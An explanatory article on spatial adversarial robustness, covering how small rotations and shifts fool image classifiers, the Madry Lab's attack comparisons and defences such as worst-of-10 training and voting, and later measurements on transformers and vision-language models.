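# Spatial robustness: the Madry Lab's work on rotations and translations that fool image classifiers

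## Adversarial examples and the rotations and translations studied

An image classifier is spatially robust if it labels a picture correctly under every small rotation and shift in some allowed range. Human vision is largely robust in this way, and people can still recognize a dog in a photograph that hangs crooked. Neural network classifiers often are not, even when they are very accurate on ordinary test images. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2019) investigated how severe this weakness is, how an attacker can find the harmful rotations and shifts, and to what extent better training fixes the problem. The work came from Aleksander Madry's group at MIT. Two years earlier, the group had published a defence against attacks that add faint noise to an image's pixels, and the 2019 paper takes most of its vocabulary from that work.

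### Classifiers, loss and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". The picture is represented as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (three per pixel if the image is in colour). The classifiers that Madry's group attacked are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple arithmetic whose results depend on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network computes a probability for every label and outputs the most probable one.

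The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on one labelled picture. It is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is 0.11, and at 0.1 it is 2.30. Training uses the gradient of the loss to change the parameters, a little at a time, in the direction that lowers the average loss over many pictures. Most attacks on image classifiers hold the parameters fixed and take the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to raise the loss.

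*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input altered so that a person still sees the same thing but the classifier gives a wrong label. The researchers searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network return a label they chose. They altered photographs that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, had labelled correctly, until it labelled every one "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time under noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, but deliberately chosen changes about a sixteenth of that size made it get every digit wrong.

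### Pixel noise and the defence against it

The definition is incomplete because nobody has a formula for when two images look the same to a person. Researchers therefore used a measure of distance between images. They subtract the original image x from the altered image x′, pixel by pixel, and take a norm of the difference. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. Both are ℓp norms. The ℓp ball around x is the set of all images whose distance from x in the chosen norm is at most a fixed limit ε.

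The choice of norm affects which changes are allowed. In a 28 by 28 pixel image with brightness from 0 to 1, changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 and an ℓ2 distance of 8.4. Turning a single black pixel white gives a distance of 1 in both norms. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 therefore allows only the first change, and an ℓ2 budget of 1 allows only the second.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued for using the ℓ∞ norm on the grounds that a classifier's output should not depend on changes the file format would discard. Digital images often store only 8 bits per pixel, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. They also introduced the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes very little computation and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε at 0.007,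 the attack altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly and changed GoogLeNet's answer. The new label was "gibbon", according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this step many times. Writing w for the parameters, y for the correct label and L for the loss, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(w, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

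The attack changes every pixel's value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns the result to the ball, which for the ℓ∞ norm means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. PGD is the standard example of a first-order attack, which searches by following the gradient of the loss.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a defence on PGD. They began by fixing a threat model, the exact set S of changes that an attacker may make to an input. They then trained the network to solve

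$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big(\max_{\delta \in S} L(w, x+\delta, y)\Big).$$

The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the allowed change δ that most increases the loss on picture x. The outer minimum represents training, which adjusts the parameters to minimize the average of these worst-case losses. In practice, PGD generates an altered copy of each training picture and the network trains on that copy, a method called adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried it with their one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues found that when the allowed changes were large, a network trained that way fitted the one-step examples but had no resistance to PGD.

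Training with PGD gave much better results. On handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the trained network classified 98.8% of unaltered test images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack Mądry and colleagues tried. On small colour photographs, with a budget of 8 on the usual 0-to-255 scale, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. PGD also seemed to be a reliable test of robustness. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same picture, it ended at many different altered images but nearly always at about the same loss, which suggested that gradient attacks were not missing much stronger adversarial examples. The same reassurance does not apply to rotations and shifts, because gradient search performs badly there. ℓ∞ adversarial training soon became a standard method and has remained one. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) describes PGD as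 the default choice for adversarial training, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) calls adversarial training the dominant framework for defence.

The guarantee covers only perturbations in the set S, for which Mądry and colleagues chose the ℓ∞ ball. They remarked in passing that fuller notions of what looks similar to a person were an important direction for future research. The group took its first step in that direction by studying rotations and translations.

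### The transformation and its limits

The experiments use three standard collections of labelled images. MNIST contains grey-scale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles. ImageNet is a much larger and harder collection of photographs in a thousand categories, which the group fed to its network at 299 by 299 pixels.

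Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, in *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice* (2017), the manuscript that grew into the 2019 paper, describe each transformation by three numbers: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. The picture turns by θ about its centre and then slides by (δu, δv). With the centre of the image as the point (0, 0), the pixel at (u, v) moves to

$$\begin{pmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \delta u \\ \delta v \end{pmatrix}.$$

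A rotation of 30° moves the pixel at (10, 0), ten places to the right of the centre, to (8.66, 5.00), because the cosine of 30° is 0.866 and the sine is 0.5. A shift of 3 pixels to the right then moves it to (11.66, 5.00). An image has no pixel at 11.66, only at 11 and 12, so the software has to work out colours for the places in between.

Bilinear interpolation gives each pixel in the transformed image a weighted average of the colours of the four nearest pixels in the original. For the pixel at (12, 5), undoing the shift and then the rotation gives the point (10.29, −0.17) in the original. The nearest pixel, (10, 0), contributes about 59% of the new colour, (11, 0) about 24%, (10, −1) about 12% and (11, −1) about 5%. This averaging slightly blurs a rotated image. It also makes the new colours vary smoothly with θ, δu and δv almost everywhere, so an attacker can compute the gradient of the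 loss with respect to these three numbers and try to run PGD on them.

The attack searches for the values of θ, δu and δv that maximise the loss. It has these three numbers to adjust, while a pixel-noise attack on a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, one for each colour value of each pixel.

Engstrom and colleagues limited the rotation angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts so that the altered picture would stay visually similar to the original. They allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size in each direction, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. Rotating or shifting a picture inside a fixed frame leaves empty areas, which the group filled with black. It also pushes part of the picture out of the frame, so the classifier might fail only because that part is missing. To check, they repeated the experiments on images with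 a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view.

### How the work developed

Engstrom and colleagues, in Madry's group, credit Fawzi and Frossard (2015) with noticing the weakness first. Their paper, *Manitest*, measures how far one must transform an image before a classifier changes its answer. It considers shifts, rotations and changes of scale, alone and together. Because degrees and pixels are different units, Fawzi and Frossard needed a common measure of distance. They used the length of a path of gradually transformed images, adding up the small pixel differences between one image and the next. The direct ℓ2 distance between the original and the final image is a poor measure, because once an object has moved clear of its original position, the distance stays the same however much further it moves or turns. Their algorithm searches outward from the original image over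 a grid of transformations, always taking the nearest unexplored one next, and stops at the first that changes the label. The image's invariance score is the length of the path to that point divided by the norm of the original image.

On CIFAR-10 they tested small convolutional networks, which image classifiers commonly used. These networks slide the same filters across the whole picture and pool the results over neighbouring pixels. Pooling should give some tolerance to movement, and the invariance scores did rise as the networks went from one layer to three. But for pictures with an average score or below, the transformation that changed the three-layer network's answer was hardly perceptible. Accuracy was a poor guide to invariance, because the third layer raised the invariance score strongly but cut the error only from 25.0% to 22.7%. An error of 22.7% is high by later standards, so the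 result left open whether better networks would still have the problem. The CIFAR-10 network that Madry's group later attacked had an error of about 7%.

The group's own work began with a short 2017 workshop paper, *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, by Logan Engstrom, Ludwig Schmidt, Dimitris Tsipras and Aleksander Madry. They used only MNIST and attacked the group's own adversarially trained network, the one that kept 89% accuracy under pixel noise. Trying every rotation and shift on a fine grid reduced its accuracy to 0.00%. They asked, "What is a more comprehensive notion of visual similarity for adversarial examples?" In the abstract, they presented the result as evidence that the choice of allowed changes is a critical design decision that the field had not examined enough. They also acknowledged two other groups who had independently fooled classifiers with spatial changes. Those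 groups used additional transformations, while the paper's title refers to the finding that rotation and translation alone were enough.

A revision of February 2018 kept the title but changed the emphasis. It added Brandon Tran as an author and extended the experiments to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The guiding question became "Are neural network classifiers robust to simple, naturally-occurring transformations of their input?" The new abstract drops the argument about definitions. It contrasts rotations and shifts with elaborate pixel noise, which is unlikely to arise without a deliberate attack, and stresses that a few tries are enough to find a harmful rotation or shift without any knowledge of the network's internals. This makes the problem as much about reliability as about security, since a classifier should also cope with images from a camera mounted at a slight angle.

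Engstrom, Tran, Tsipras, Schmidt and Madry presented the final version, under the new title, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in June 2019. Its abstract opens with the field's focus on ℓp norms and devotes most of the remaining space to two topics that the 2018 abstract had left out, though the revised manuscript already covered both. The first is defence. Training with random rotations and shifts helps relatively little, but training on the hardest of several transformations, combined with a vote over several altered copies of each test image, helps significantly. The second is that gradient search does not reliably find the worst rotations and shifts, which leads Engstrom and colleagues to call spatial robustness "a fundamentally different setting requiring additional study".

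## How fooling rotations and translations are found, and how often they exist

### Three search methods

Engstrom and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the angle and the two shifts for an attack.

The first-order attack is PGD on these three parameters, starting from a random angle and random shifts. The group ran 200 steps per picture, each 1% of a parameter's range, which is enough to cross the whole range. The attacker needs full access to the network, because computing the gradient requires the network's weights.

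Grid search needs no gradient. The group took 5 evenly spaced values for each shift and 31 for the angle, and tried all 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 combinations on every picture. For a CIFAR-10 image, the shifts were −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels, and the angles were 2° apart. A picture counts as correct only if the network labels all 775 versions correctly, and grid accuracy is the share of test pictures that do. Trying every combination is practical because there are only three parameters. It is infeasible for pixel noise, since even two settings for each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image would give a number of combinations more than 900 digits long.

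Worst-of-10 draws ten random transformations from the attack space and keeps the one on which the network does worst. In the general form, worst-of-k, k = 1 is a single random draw, and increasing k brings the method closer to an exhaustive search. Like grid search, it needs only the network's outputs, so an attacker could use it against a classifier running on someone else's server. The attacker can also prepare all ten images in advance, because no try depends on the result of an earlier one.

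### Results on standard networks

Engstrom and colleagues ran the attacks on a small convolutional network for MNIST and on two ResNets (a widely used family of deep convolutional networks), one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. They trained all three with no special defence. The table gives each network's accuracy under each attack.

| How the transformation is chosen | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
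|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation (natural accuracy) | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random draw | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| First-order attack, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid search, 775 trials | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |
| Grid search, shifts only | 89.80% | 66.17% | 60.42% |
| Grid search, rotations only | 70.98% | 24.71% | 44.98% |

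Grid search reduced accuracy from 99.31% to 26.02% on MNIST, from 92.62% to 2.80% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.96% to 31.42% on ImageNet. Almost every CIFAR-10 photograph therefore has at least one small rotation and shift that makes the network mislabel it.

A single random transformation lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by about 32 percentage points. Because no attacker chose the transformation, this drop is the most direct evidence that the weakness could matter in ordinary use. However, the random angles were spread evenly over the whole range, and ordinary photographs are rarely tilted by 20° or 30°.

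Rotations caused more errors than shifts on all three datasets, and combining them caused more than either alone. The effect of combining them was largest on MNIST, where rotations alone left 29% of the digits misclassified, shifts alone 10%, and the two together 74%. The separate attacks could account for at most 39% of the digits, so more than a third were misclassified only when rotation and shift were combined.

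Pictures also differ a great deal in how easy they are to attack. If every CIFAR-10 image had the same 39% chance of failing under a random transformation, ten independent draws would leave an accuracy of 0.61 to the tenth power, or less than 1%. Worst-of-10 left 20%, because some pictures fail under only a few transformations, which ten random draws often miss. The group also found this variation when it counted how many of the 775 transformations in the grid caused errors. Most pictures failed under only a small share of them, but about a tenth of the MNIST digits that the network had originally labelled correctly failed under at least a fifth.

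The ImageNet network was more robust than the CIFAR-10 network, partly because of its training. Standard training for both datasets includes random cropping, which shows the network each object in slightly different positions. When the group trained an ImageNet network without random cropping, grid accuracy fell from 31.42% to 16.52%. On CIFAR-10, the same change made little difference because accuracy was already so low, falling from 2.80% to 1.86%.

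### Why following the gradient fails

The first-order attack used far more computation than worst-of-10 and had full access to the network, yet it was weaker on every dataset. On CIFAR-10 it left 62.69% accuracy, while ten random guesses left 20.13%. It was slightly weaker than a single random draw on CIFAR-10 and barely stronger on ImageNet, where it left 63.12% accuracy and the random draw left 63.39%. Anyone who had tested the CIFAR-10 network with PGD alone, the standard test for pixel noise, would have concluded that its worst-case accuracy was about 63%, when it is actually below 3%.

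To find the cause, Engstrom and colleagues took a few pictures from each dataset and plotted the loss as a function of the angle and the horizontal shift. The surfaces have many separate peaks, most of them low. A search that always climbs goes up the peak nearest its starting point and stops at the top, even if the loss there is too low for the image to be misclassified. The MNIST surfaces have fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient is close to zero and gives the search no direction to follow.

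With pixel noise, by contrast, PGD reached nearly the same loss from many different starting points, so it hardly mattered which local maximum it found. Engstrom and colleagues conjecture that the difference arises because rotations and translations have so few parameters. This is plausible, since a search over thousands of pixel values has more ways to escape a low maximum than a search over three numbers, but the plots alone cannot confirm it.

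The angles that cause errors are similarly irregular. For 50 random pictures from each dataset, the group marked every angle at which the network was wrong. These angles are scattered among angles that give correct answers, rather than forming one continuous range beyond some safe limit. The network can misclassify a picture at a moderate angle and classify it correctly at a larger one, so testing only at the extremes, say at −30° and 30°, can miss many errors.

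Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) also found that gradient search was weaker than grid search. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, they tested both on networks trained to resist rotations and translations. One of their CIFAR-10 networks had 89.87% accuracy under the gradient attack but only 69.74% under grid search.

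### What a grid can miss

Grid search is the strongest of the three attacks, but it is not exhaustive, because angles and shifts vary continuously and a harmful transformation may lie between two grid points. Accuracy under grid search is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Adding points to the grid can only lower the measured accuracy or leave it unchanged.

Accuracy under a grid search differed widely between the 2017 workshop paper and the 2019 paper. In 2017, Engstrom and colleagues used a finer grid, with shifts in steps of one pixel and 100 angles, for a total of 4,900 trials. It reduced the accuracy of a standard MNIST network from 99.17% to 0.01%, compared with 26.02% in the 2019 paper. The finer grid does not explain the whole difference, because the papers also used different networks, and the 2017 network was clearly more fragile. Under one random transformation, which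 does not involve the grid, it scored 81.88%, while the 2019 network scored 94.23%.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of the grid by comparing results for the same networks on the 775-point grid and on one of 7,500 points (10 values for each shift and 75 for the angle). On CIFAR-10, the finer grid lowered the accuracy of three networks by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points, in one case from 70.35% to 68.28%. On photographs of house numbers, the drop was less than one point. The coarse grid was a good approximation for these networks, and the group used it for the rest of their experiments to save computation.

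However, all the networks in that comparison had been trained to resist the attack, and a standard network may have more harmful transformations between grid points. This hardly matters on CIFAR-10, where a standard network's accuracy is already close to zero. The ImageNet figure of 31.42% is less certain, because five values spread over a range of 24 pixels either way leave gaps of 12 pixels between neighbouring shifts. The true worst-case accuracy could be well below that figure.

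Other groups also found that standard networks have low accuracy under this attack, though the exact value depends on the network. Yang and colleagues trained five CIFAR-10 networks without rotations and found an average grid accuracy of 9.52%. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, repeated the attack on 1,000 test images from each dataset and found accuracies of 5.9% on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% on MNIST.

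### Cropping and black borders

An obvious objection to these results is that the network makes mistakes because the frame cuts off part of the image or because the black wedges are unfamiliar, and that the change in position matters little.

Engstrom and colleagues tested whether loss of image content explains the errors by adding a wide black border to the images, a setting they call the "black canvas", and training new networks on them. Grid accuracy was 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet. The ImageNet network did much worse than the one tested with cropping (31.42%), so loss of content cannot explain its errors.

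On CIFAR-10, the separate results for shifts and rotations are more mixed. With nothing cut off, accuracy under shifts alone was 83.38%, compared with 66.17% in the main experiment, so cropping probably caused some of the earlier drop. Accuracy under rotations alone was only 12.44%, about half the earlier figure, and rotations account for most of the failures on the black canvas. These comparisons are approximate because the bordered images required newly trained networks.

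The black canvas adds more black to the picture, so it does not address the second possibility. To test that, the group filled the empty areas of CIFAR-10 images with a mirror image of the picture's edge. Grid accuracy was 5.37% with the mirrored fill and 8.08% with the black one, so on this comparison removing the black areas did not help the network. The 8.08% should match the 2.80% in the main results, since the paper describes the same set-up and the natural accuracy is the same, 92.62%. The paper does not explain the difference, so the mirrored result is best compared only with the 8.08%.

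A network trained on rotated and shifted pictures with black fill lost about 19 points of grid accuracy when the group tested it with mirrored fill. Networks evidently learn something about the artificial edges as well as about rotated objects.

Tramèr and Boneh point out that the black areas also make the attack easy to detect on CIFAR-10. A program could check each picture for black wedges and handle the pictures that have them separately. This would stop an attacker who used the method exactly as Engstrom and colleagues implemented it, but it would not help with a photograph from a tilted camera, which has real scenery up to the edges of the frame.

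### Shifts that a camera could produce

Later researchers removed the artificial edges. *Lost in Translation*, a 2022 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, used ImageNet pictures with an exact outline of the main object. Its search used the outline to reject any rotation or shift that would push part of the object out of the frame. The search also rejected any that would need black padding, and it could zoom in where necessary. Every altered picture was therefore a natural image with the whole object in view. Accuracy still fell consistently across a large set of classifiers, which is stronger evidence against the objection than either padding experiment.

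Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, a separate paper with the same main title, studied much smaller movements. They resized each ImageNet picture to 256 by 256 pixels, cut out a 224 by 224 window, and moved the window by as little as one pixel. A one-pixel sideways move removes a column of pixels from one side of the picture and adds a new column on the other, as happens when a camera turns very slightly. They used 1,000 pictures in which the main object stays inside every possible window.

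They count a network as robust on a picture if no allowed shift changes its output, whether or not that output is correct. A network therefore passes if it labels a dog as a truck in every window, but fails if it switches from one wrong label to another. This means their percentages can't be compared with the grid accuracies above, which count correct answers.

By this measure, a shift of at most one pixel could change the label on 13.6% of the pictures for ResNet-50, the type of network that Engstrom and colleagues attacked on ImageNet. Of two newer models trained on far more images, only DINOv2 did better. The label changed on 6.6% of the pictures for DINOv2, which was trained without labels, and on 14.6% for OpenCLIP, which was trained on two billion pictures with captions. With shifts of up to nine pixels, the figures rose to 30.2% for ResNet-50, 15.8% for DINOv2 and 34.8% for OpenCLIP.

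Shifman and Weiss give more prominence to a higher figure of about 40%, which comes from a stricter test. Many programs use a model's internal description of a picture, a long list of numbers, instead of a label. They tested the stability of this description by using it to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class. A one-pixel shift could change the closest match for 43% of the images with OpenCLIP and 38% with DINOv2. All 1,300 candidates show the same kind of object, so the change may only be from one golf ball to another, for example. The result is a concern for image search and similar uses, but it is weak evidence of how often a classifier would be wrong.

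### Measurements on newer models

The networks in the 2022 and 2024 studies are no longer the state of the art. Many newer image encoders, the components that turn a picture into a list of numbers, are transformers, which divide the picture into patches and compare them with one another. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) measured the worst-case accuracy of several transformers on ImageNet under two realistic kinds of shift. One moved the cropping window, as Shifman and Weiss had done, and the other moved the picture by fractions of a pixel. A transformer redesigned to be stable under such shifts consistently had higher worst-case accuracy than the standard designs, including ViT and Swin.

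Shifts and rotations can also change the answers of vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked such models questions with short fixed answers, such as yes or no, and checked whether the answer changed when they altered the picture. They shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels, with whatever left one side reappearing on the other, and rotated them by 30° in each direction, enlarging the canvas so that nothing was cut off. In one example, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered that a picture contained two monarch butterflies, but gave the opposite answer after a shift of two pixels. The model's stated probabilities often changed by a large amount, so not all of the changed answers were close calls.

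Across five open models, at least one of the shifts changed the answer for between 11% and 24% of the questions, and at least one of the two rotations changed it for between 14% and 30%. Two commercial models were no more robust. On 560 pictures, at least one shift changed the answer for 19% of the questions with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and at least one rotation changed it for 15% and 16%, respectively. Any single shift changed only 7% or 8% of either model's answers. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, so these figures don't measure the strongest current systems.

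These numbers also count all changed answers, including those that went from wrong to right. They may understate the effect of rotation, because Rosenfeld and colleagues tried only two angles and harmful angles can lie anywhere between them. They may also overstate it, because some questions depend on the picture's orientation. For example, the answer to "Is the squirrel climbing up?" can reasonably change when the picture is rotated.

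*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) acknowledges the same difficulty for questions about where things are in a picture. As a check, it also tested vision-language models with changes that leave every object in place, such as altering the image's light and colour. These changed the models' answers about as often as shifts and rotations did, so confusion about orientation is unlikely to be the main explanation, and the instability is not limited to movement.

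## Defences: training on hard transformations and voting over several

Standard training data contains few tilted pictures, so an obvious remedy is to add some. Engstrom and colleagues tried this first, then tested two stronger defences. One trains the network on hard transformations, and the other takes a vote over the trained network's predictions for several transformed copies of a picture.

### Training on random transformations

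For data augmentation, the group rotated and shifted each picture by random amounts each time the network trained on it. One version drew these amounts from the range allowed to the attacker, and another from a wider range of up to 40° and about 13% of the image size.

Augmentation helped much more on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. Training on the attack space raised grid accuracy from 26.02% to 95.79% on MNIST and from 2.80% to 58.90% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, grid accuracy rose only from 31.42% to 32.90%, while natural accuracy fell from 75.96% to 65.96%. The ImageNet network's grid accuracy under translations alone fell from 60.42% to 45.72%. Training on a wider range of transformations added another one to three points of grid accuracy on each dataset.

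Augmentation improves the average case more than the worst case. Under a single random transformation, the augmented CIFAR-10 network was right 90.92% of the time, almost as often as the standard network on unaltered pictures, but its grid accuracy was 32 points lower. Suppose the network misclassifies a picture under only five of the 775 transformations in the grid. A random draw would hit one of those five less than 1% of the time, so training on random draws does little to correct the errors.

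### Training on the hardest of ten

The group's earlier defence against pixel noise trained the network on the worst altered copy of each picture. The same objective for rotations and shifts is

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big(\max_{(\delta u,\,\delta v,\,\theta)\in S} L\big(w,\,T(x;\delta u,\delta v,\theta),\,y\big)\Big),$$

where T(x; δu, δv, θ) is the picture x after the rotation and shift, and S is the attack space. PGD is unreliable for this inner maximum, and a grid search would multiply the training time by several hundred. Engstrom and colleagues therefore approximated the maximum with worst-of-10.

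In each training step, the program runs the network on ten transformed copies of every picture in the batch and keeps the copy of each picture with the highest loss. It then computes the gradient of the loss on the kept copies and adjusts the parameters as usual. Worst-of-10 training therefore needs ten forward passes per picture to compute the losses and one backward pass to compute the gradient, while ordinary training needs one of each. If both kinds of pass take about the same amount of computation, 11 passes instead of 2 is 5.5 times the work, close to the factor of roughly six that the group reports.

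Grid accuracy rose to 97.32% on MNIST, 69.17% on CIFAR-10 and 52.76% on ImageNet. The ImageNet network also kept its natural accuracy, at 76.14%, which shows that a network can learn to handle rotated photographs without getting worse at upright ones. This is surprising because the milder training on random transformations had lowered natural accuracy by ten points. The paper does not explain the difference.

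### Voting over altered copies

The third defence needs no change to training. The program makes several copies of each picture, randomly rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5% of the image size. The network labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the answer. This relies on the finding that only a few transformations of most pictures fool the network. If an attacker has found one of these, a small further rotation will often bring the picture back to an angle that the network classifies correctly.

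The table gives grid accuracy for each kind of training, first with a single answer and then with the vote.

| Training | MNIST, single | MNIST, vote | CIFAR-10, single | CIFAR-10, vote | ImageNet, single | ImageNet, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.02% | 18.80% | 2.80% | 7.85% | 31.42% | 40.21% |
| Random, up to 30° | 95.79% | 95.32% | 58.90% | 69.65% | 32.90% | 44.46% |
| Random, up to 40° | 96.95% | 97.65% | 61.69% | 76.54% | 33.86% | 46.98% |
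| Worst-of-10, up to 30° | 97.32% | 96.95% | 69.17% | 77.33% | 52.76% | 56.45% |
| Worst-of-10, up to 40° | 97.88% | 98.47% | 71.15% | 81.52% | 50.23% | 56.23% |

Worst-of-10 training and voting together gave the best results on every dataset: about 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. But voting lowered the standard MNIST network's accuracy from 26.02% to 18.80%. This is probably because voting adds its own rotation to the attacker's. If the attacker has turned a digit by 30°, some copies in the vote are turned by up to 45°, which is more than the network can handle. The other MNIST results fit this explanation, since the networks trained on rotations up to 30° lost a little accuracy from voting and those trained on rotations up to 40° gained some.

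Voting can also lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. It cut the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on them from 92.62% to 80.37%, but raised it from 91.00% to 93.40% for the network given worst-of-10 training with rotations of up to 40°.

The voting results are harder to interpret than the others because the vote is random, so the same picture can get different labels on different tries. The paper does not state how many copies vote, or whether the program drew new copies for each of the 775 grid points. If it did, the test was severe, because a vote that goes wrong 1% of the time on every version of a picture would have only a 0.04% chance of being right on all 775. If the program reused one set of draws, the test was more lenient than a real attack, since an attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until a vote went wrong.

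Other researchers have used test-time transformations against pixel noise. Perez (2021), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test Time Transformation Ensembling*, reported a gain of 2.21% on ImageNet from adding them to an existing defence. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, combined the network's internal features instead of its final answers. They shifted the picture by every whole number of pixels up to a small limit, computed a feature map for each shifted copy, realigned each map with the original and averaged the maps. An attacker tunes pixel noise to one exact image position, so its effects on the shifted copies differ and partly cancel. If the effects on N copies are uncorrelated, averaging shrinks them by a factor of about √N.

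Lao and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 network already adversarially trained against pixel noise. Under a 20-step PGD attack, its accuracy rose from 48.22% to 56.08%, while its accuracy on unattacked images barely changed. Against an attacker who knows every shift and follows the gradient through all the copies, accuracy was 53.58%, so about two-thirds of the gain remained.

### Stronger search and a penalty for changed outputs

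Engstrom and colleagues conjectured that a more reliable search for the worst transformation during training would improve robustness further. A search over ten random draws could be improved considerably, but experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that a different change to training matters more.

They added a penalty for giving different outputs on two versions of the same picture. Writing p(x) for the network's label probabilities on the original and p(x′) for those on a transformed copy, the training loss becomes

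$$L(w,x',y) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p(x)\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. The weight λ sets how much this term counts. If there are only two labels and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on the copy, it classifies both correctly, but the divergence is 0.31. Training therefore discourages large changes in the probabilities even when the predicted label stays the same.

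With worst-of-10 search, the penalty raised average grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 over five training runs from 71.17% to 77.47%, removing about a fifth of the remaining errors. It needs little extra computation. The penalty also helped without any search for hard transformations. When training used one random transformation per picture, it raised accuracy from 58.29% to 73.50%, which is higher than worst-of-10 search reached without the penalty. Yang and colleagues chose λ by its grid accuracy on the test images, which probably inflated the results slightly, but a wide range of values beat training without a penalty.

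With the penalty in place, going from one random draw to ten raised grid accuracy from 73.40% to 77.34%, but going to twenty raised it only to 77.52%. The group estimated that the increase from ten to twenty took about three times as much training time.

Gradient search is a poor attack, and without the penalty it was also slightly worse than worst-of-10 for training, at 69.74% compared with 71.17%. More surprisingly, it was better with the penalty, when five gradient steps per picture gave up to 78.93%, the highest figure in the group's main comparison. A method's strength as an attack therefore does not reliably predict its value in training. The conjecture is still open, because nobody in these experiments trained on the true worst case, which would have required a grid search at every step.

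A more recent method, from *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), applies the same idea of consistency to the parts of the picture that a network relies on. It searches for a small set of image regions that is enough to support the network's answer, then trains the network to rely on the corresponding regions after a flip or rotation. On ImageNet, this raised average accuracy on transformed pictures by 0.55 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 for ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network. Natural accuracy fell by at most 0.30 points. The gains are small, and gains in average accuracy are weak evidence of robustness in the worst case.

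### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Yang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, robustness to rotations and shifts does not reduce natural accuracy. They assign every possible picture to exactly one group, which consists of the slightly rotated and shifted versions of one scene. The natural loss of a classifier f is its average loss on unmodified pictures. Its robust loss is its average loss when each picture is replaced with the member of its group on which f does worst.

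The theorem assumes unlimited data and a family of classifiers that includes every function giving the same output for all members of each group. It also assumes that all members of a group have the same correct label or, if labels are uncertain, the same label probabilities.

The argument is short. Let f* give every group the single output with the lowest average loss for that group's labels. No classifier can have a lower natural loss, because the labels give no reason to treat members of a group differently. Since f* has the same output on every member, its worst case is the same as its ordinary case. For any other classifier f, the robust loss is at least as high as the natural loss, because the worst member of the group is at least as bad as the picture itself. Together these give

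$$L_{\mathrm{rob}}(f^*) = L_{\mathrm{nat}}(f^*) \le L_{\mathrm{nat}}(f) \le L_{\mathrm{rob}}(f).$$

So f* minimizes both losses, and any other classifier with the lowest robust loss also has the lowest natural loss. If every member of each group occurs in the data and the loss function is injective, then every classifier with the lowest natural loss gives the same output for all members of a group and also has the lowest robust loss.

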